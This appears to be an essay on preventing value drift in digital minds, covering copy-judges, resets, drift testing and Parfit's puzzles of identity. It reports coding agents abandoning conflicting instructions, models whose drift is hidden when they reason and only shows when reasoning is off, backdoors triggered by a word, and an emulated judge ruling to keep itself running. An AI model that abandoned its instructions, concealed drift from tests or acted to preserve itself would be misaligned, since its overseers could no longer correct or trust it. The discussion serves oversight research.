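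A digital mind from 2100 that has to judge a dispute in 2600 must first learn about five centuries of history, which could change its values. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore suggests starting many copies and giving them the facts and arguments in different orders. If the order affects their verdicts, something has probably influenced them that should not have. A copy that knows less can also question one that knows more, or read a summary of its reasoning, and object if the more informed copy has broken a rule that the original mind never wanted broken.

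But extra judges help only with independent mistakes, and all of these judges are copies of one mind. If in 1% of cases they share a prejudice, or whoever briefs them leaves the same fact out of every briefing, no number of judges will bring the error rate much below 1%. An emulated human judge might also want to go on living, and so might rule in whatever way seemed likely to keep it running.

Sometimes the judges will disagree. An institution that feared drift above all could choose a safe but inferior option and keep the troublesome argument away from its members in future. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that, in the extreme case, it could stop philosophy and technological progress altogether. Its values would then be stable because no new ideas or technologies would challenge them.

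### Resets and tests

Judges are too slow for everyday decisions, so *AGI and Lock-in* also proposes frequently returning working minds to a tested state. A mind that restarts every morning can drift for only a day, and its keepers only have to test how it responds to a day's events. However, a reset does not make the mind less open to persuasion, so an argument that persuaded it on Monday will probably persuade the restored copy on Tuesday.

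Frequent resets are also impossible for work that takes years, such as scientific research. Instead, copies that spend much less time on the subject could approve each new idea before anyone uses it. These copies might not understand every step, but they could stop a disaster.

The remaining safeguard is to test a mind as it changes, not just at the start. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents often abandoned instructions that conflicted with their strongly held values, such as privacy, and that this drift can develop gradually and in response to their surroundings.

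Later tests can also miss a change. Kaplan (2026) found this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason in writing before it answers. Kaplan trained versions of the model on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. Kaplan then asked each version 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether it would take more resources or freedom than its task required. The table gives the fall in acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

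| Share of harmful advice | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 | 15 |
| 75% | 1 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 36 |
| 100% | 12 | 43 |

At 75%, the model seemed unchanged as long as it reasoned first, but the same weights gave far worse answers with reasoning off. The written reasoning was about as acceptable as the answers that followed, so it was not a cover for bad intentions. Apparently it overrode an inclination that had already changed. Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a model could pass its tests and then behave differently in use. An emulated person might likewise do well in a leisurely interview and badly when exhausted.

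Kaplan used another language model to grade the answers. The grader's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after the change, but the grader will miss a change that affects only things it cannot detect. A single average can also hide drift. In an earlier trial by Kaplan, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same even though some of them had shifted.

Testing is harder if the changed mind has a reason to hide the change. Betley and colleagues trained models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the user's message. Testers might never try that word, and they cannot produce some inputs at all. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of the factors of a very large number, which are practically impossible to find but easy to check. A mind could behave well until somebody showed it such factors. The proposed remedies are to supervise the mind whenever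 something unprecedented happens, and to read its intentions directly from its internal activity, as far as anyone can interpret that activity.

*AGI and Lock-in* concludes that, more likely than not, an institution could eliminate almost any internal drift it wanted to. This is much weaker than its claim about storage.

### Is there anything to compare with?

Critics in online debates about AI safety raise the more fundamental objection that error correction works for bits because the correct value is whatever the computer originally wrote. There is no such record of the right effects for an agent to have on the world. Each higher level of a system also brings new kinds of error that the checks below it cannot catch. Comparing duplicate copies reveals a flipped bit, but not a virus that someone has installed in every copy. At the level of a neural network and its influence on people, it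 is no longer clear what counts as an error.

The critics add that monitoring can never keep up with the side effects of a system's parts. Working out everything that one part does takes many other parts, which have side effects of their own. Checks also take time, during which a small effect can spread beyond the monitors' reach. If some side effects happen to improve the survival of the parts that produce them, those effects will become more common, especially the ones the monitors overlook.

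One reply is that stored originals and independent judges provide a partial reference. The keepers cannot look up the correct effect of a decision on the world, but they can run the original to find out whether it would have approved of the decision. They also don't need to track every effect, since a person who causes an unforeseeable accident has not changed her values. Side effects matter for value drift mainly when they come back and alter the mind, and the keepers can check the mind itself for such changes.

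The argument about monitoring is also too broad, because a check can take much less work than the calculation it covers, as a checksum does. But checksums rely on a rule of arithmetic, and nobody knows a similar rule for values.

The objection is therefore right that the reliability of stored bits does not extend to values. A judge can assess only the decisions it is shown, its answer may depend on how the case is described, and the original had no opinion on some new questions. But the objection does not show that drift is undetectable, because large changes, such as a doctor's loss of concern for her patients, would be plain to almost any judge who had known her before.

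### Which changes to correct

Even if every change in a digital mind's values could be detected, its keepers would still have to decide which changes to undo. Preserving the wrong values forever could be a disaster. Formation Research, a group that studies how harmful regimes might become permanent, agrees that error correction could preserve a digital mind's values indefinitely, and treats this as a danger. An emulated dictator might rule unchanged for as long as the hardware lasted, whereas a human dictator eventually dies and is succeeded by someone at least slightly different.

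Formation Research suggests forcing such a ruler to restart regularly, or deliberately adding errors to its data. It acknowledges that errors would probably make the mind less capable in general, when the aim is to make it worse only at oppression. Errors might also just make the ruler more reckless, since random noise in the experiments on chat models weakened the models' restraint without improving their aims.

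Ordinary people change over their lives and are often glad of it. Suppose a memory fault made a woman with a digital mind less ambitious and more patient, and went unnoticed for two years. When her keepers find the fault, she says she likes herself better this way and asks them not to undo the change. However, before the fault, she had signed an instruction to restore her after any such change. The change counts as value drift, but that does not settle whether her keepers should follow her earlier instruction or her present wishes.

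In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a case much like a series of bit flips. A surgeon has a row of switches connected to a patient's brain. Each switch replaces a few of the patient's memories with false memories of Napoleon's life, or makes the patient's character slightly more like Napoleon's. The patient clearly survives one switch, but nothing of the old personality remains after all of them. It is hard to believe that any single switch determines whether the patient survives.

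Parfit uses a second series to test the idea that the patient survives throughout the first because the brain is still there. This time surgeons also replace the cells, until the person who wakes up is an exact replica of Greta Garbo with none of the patient's original body. That person is plainly someone else. Parfit concludes that in the middle of the series, the question "Is it still me?" has no answer. Once we knew exactly which memories, traits and cells remained, there would be nothing further to find out.

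If Parfit is right, the keepers cannot find the number of errors at which the woman ceases to exist and restore her just before she reaches it. They can only measure how much of her is left. In an earlier essay, *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he distinguishes two such measures. Connectedness is the number and strength of direct links, such as remembering an experience or still having the same trait. Continuity is an unbroken chain of such links. Over five hundred years, the woman might always remember the day before and yet end up with almost nothing in common with the person who was scanned.

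### The earlier self and the present one

Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman supports the case for restoration. The nobleman expects to inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He therefore signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses these ideals, she should regard him as a corrupted later self. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that the older man cannot release her from it. Similarly, the woman's keepers may feel bound by the instruction she signed.

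A person's later wishes do not always count, even if she has not become a new self. Someone who has asked a friend to withhold cigarettes cannot cancel the request by begging for one, because addiction impairs judgement. If the fault had left the woman like EVR, who could discuss a decision sensibly but not make a good one, her keepers would have a similar reason to set aside what she now says. But she is managing her life well, and Parfit points out that most of us think a person of sound mind can always release others from a promise they made to her. Similarly, if a general orders an attack and tells the troops to ignore any later order, they should still retreat if he changes his mind.

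The idea of successive selves is also a reason not to restore the woman's earlier character. If her earlier self ended when her character changed, restoring that character would end her present self, who wants to live. If she is the same person as before, the choice is hers and she has made it. Her earlier signature is not enough in either case. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) also argues that the nobleman's case is more complicated than Parfit thought, and that Parfit's view of persons might be far harder to live by than he acknowledged.

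When a flipped bit changes a digital mind's values, the lack of a reason behind the change does not settle whether to reverse it. Illness, hormones and chance meetings change people too, and nobody proposes to reverse every result. The mind's approval of her new values is weak evidence for keeping them, because most people approve of the values they have, and an error that made her cruel might also make her content to be cruel. The original's wish to return is weak evidence for the same reason, so starting a fresh copy as a judge would only repeat the earlier self's preference.

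If she did become cruel, the keepers could act without deciding whether she was still the same person. Parfit observes that the case for detaining a dangerous person depends on what that person is like now. Her cruelty would justify restricting what she does, such as by keeping her away from patients or an army, before it justified erasing her.

### Resetting a person

*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and that artificial minds might deserve moral concern too. It adds that some artificial minds could perhaps be built so that resets did them no harm. Resets would harm an emulated person, though. Examining her thoroughly could involve running thousands of copies of her in separate conversations, some of them under stress or the influence of simulated drugs, and each copy might be a person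 who knew she would live for only an afternoon.

The harm of a reset grows with the time it erases. If the keepers find the fault within an hour, restoring the woman is much like treating a concussion, and she would probably thank them. After two years, a reset would destroy friendships and everything she had learned since the fault, and after fifty it would remove most of what she now regards as her life. Her earlier instruction is therefore a good reason to repair her promptly, but it gives little support for a late repair that she refuses.

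It also matters whether the restored woman could answer for what she did between the fault and the restoration. Parfit argues that someone deserves less punishment for an old crime when few psychological connections remain to the person who committed it. If the changed woman harmed a patient, and her keepers then restored a checkpoint from before the fault, the restored woman would have no memory of the act and perhaps none of the traits that led to it. Punishing her would make little sense, but the patient would have nobody else to hold responsible.

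Her keepers could start the earlier version from its checkpoint and leave the present one running, an option that the Russian's wife lacked. Neither version would have to disappear, but each would remember the same home, career and friends as her own. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that copies of one human brain could come into conflict because each would want happiness for itself.
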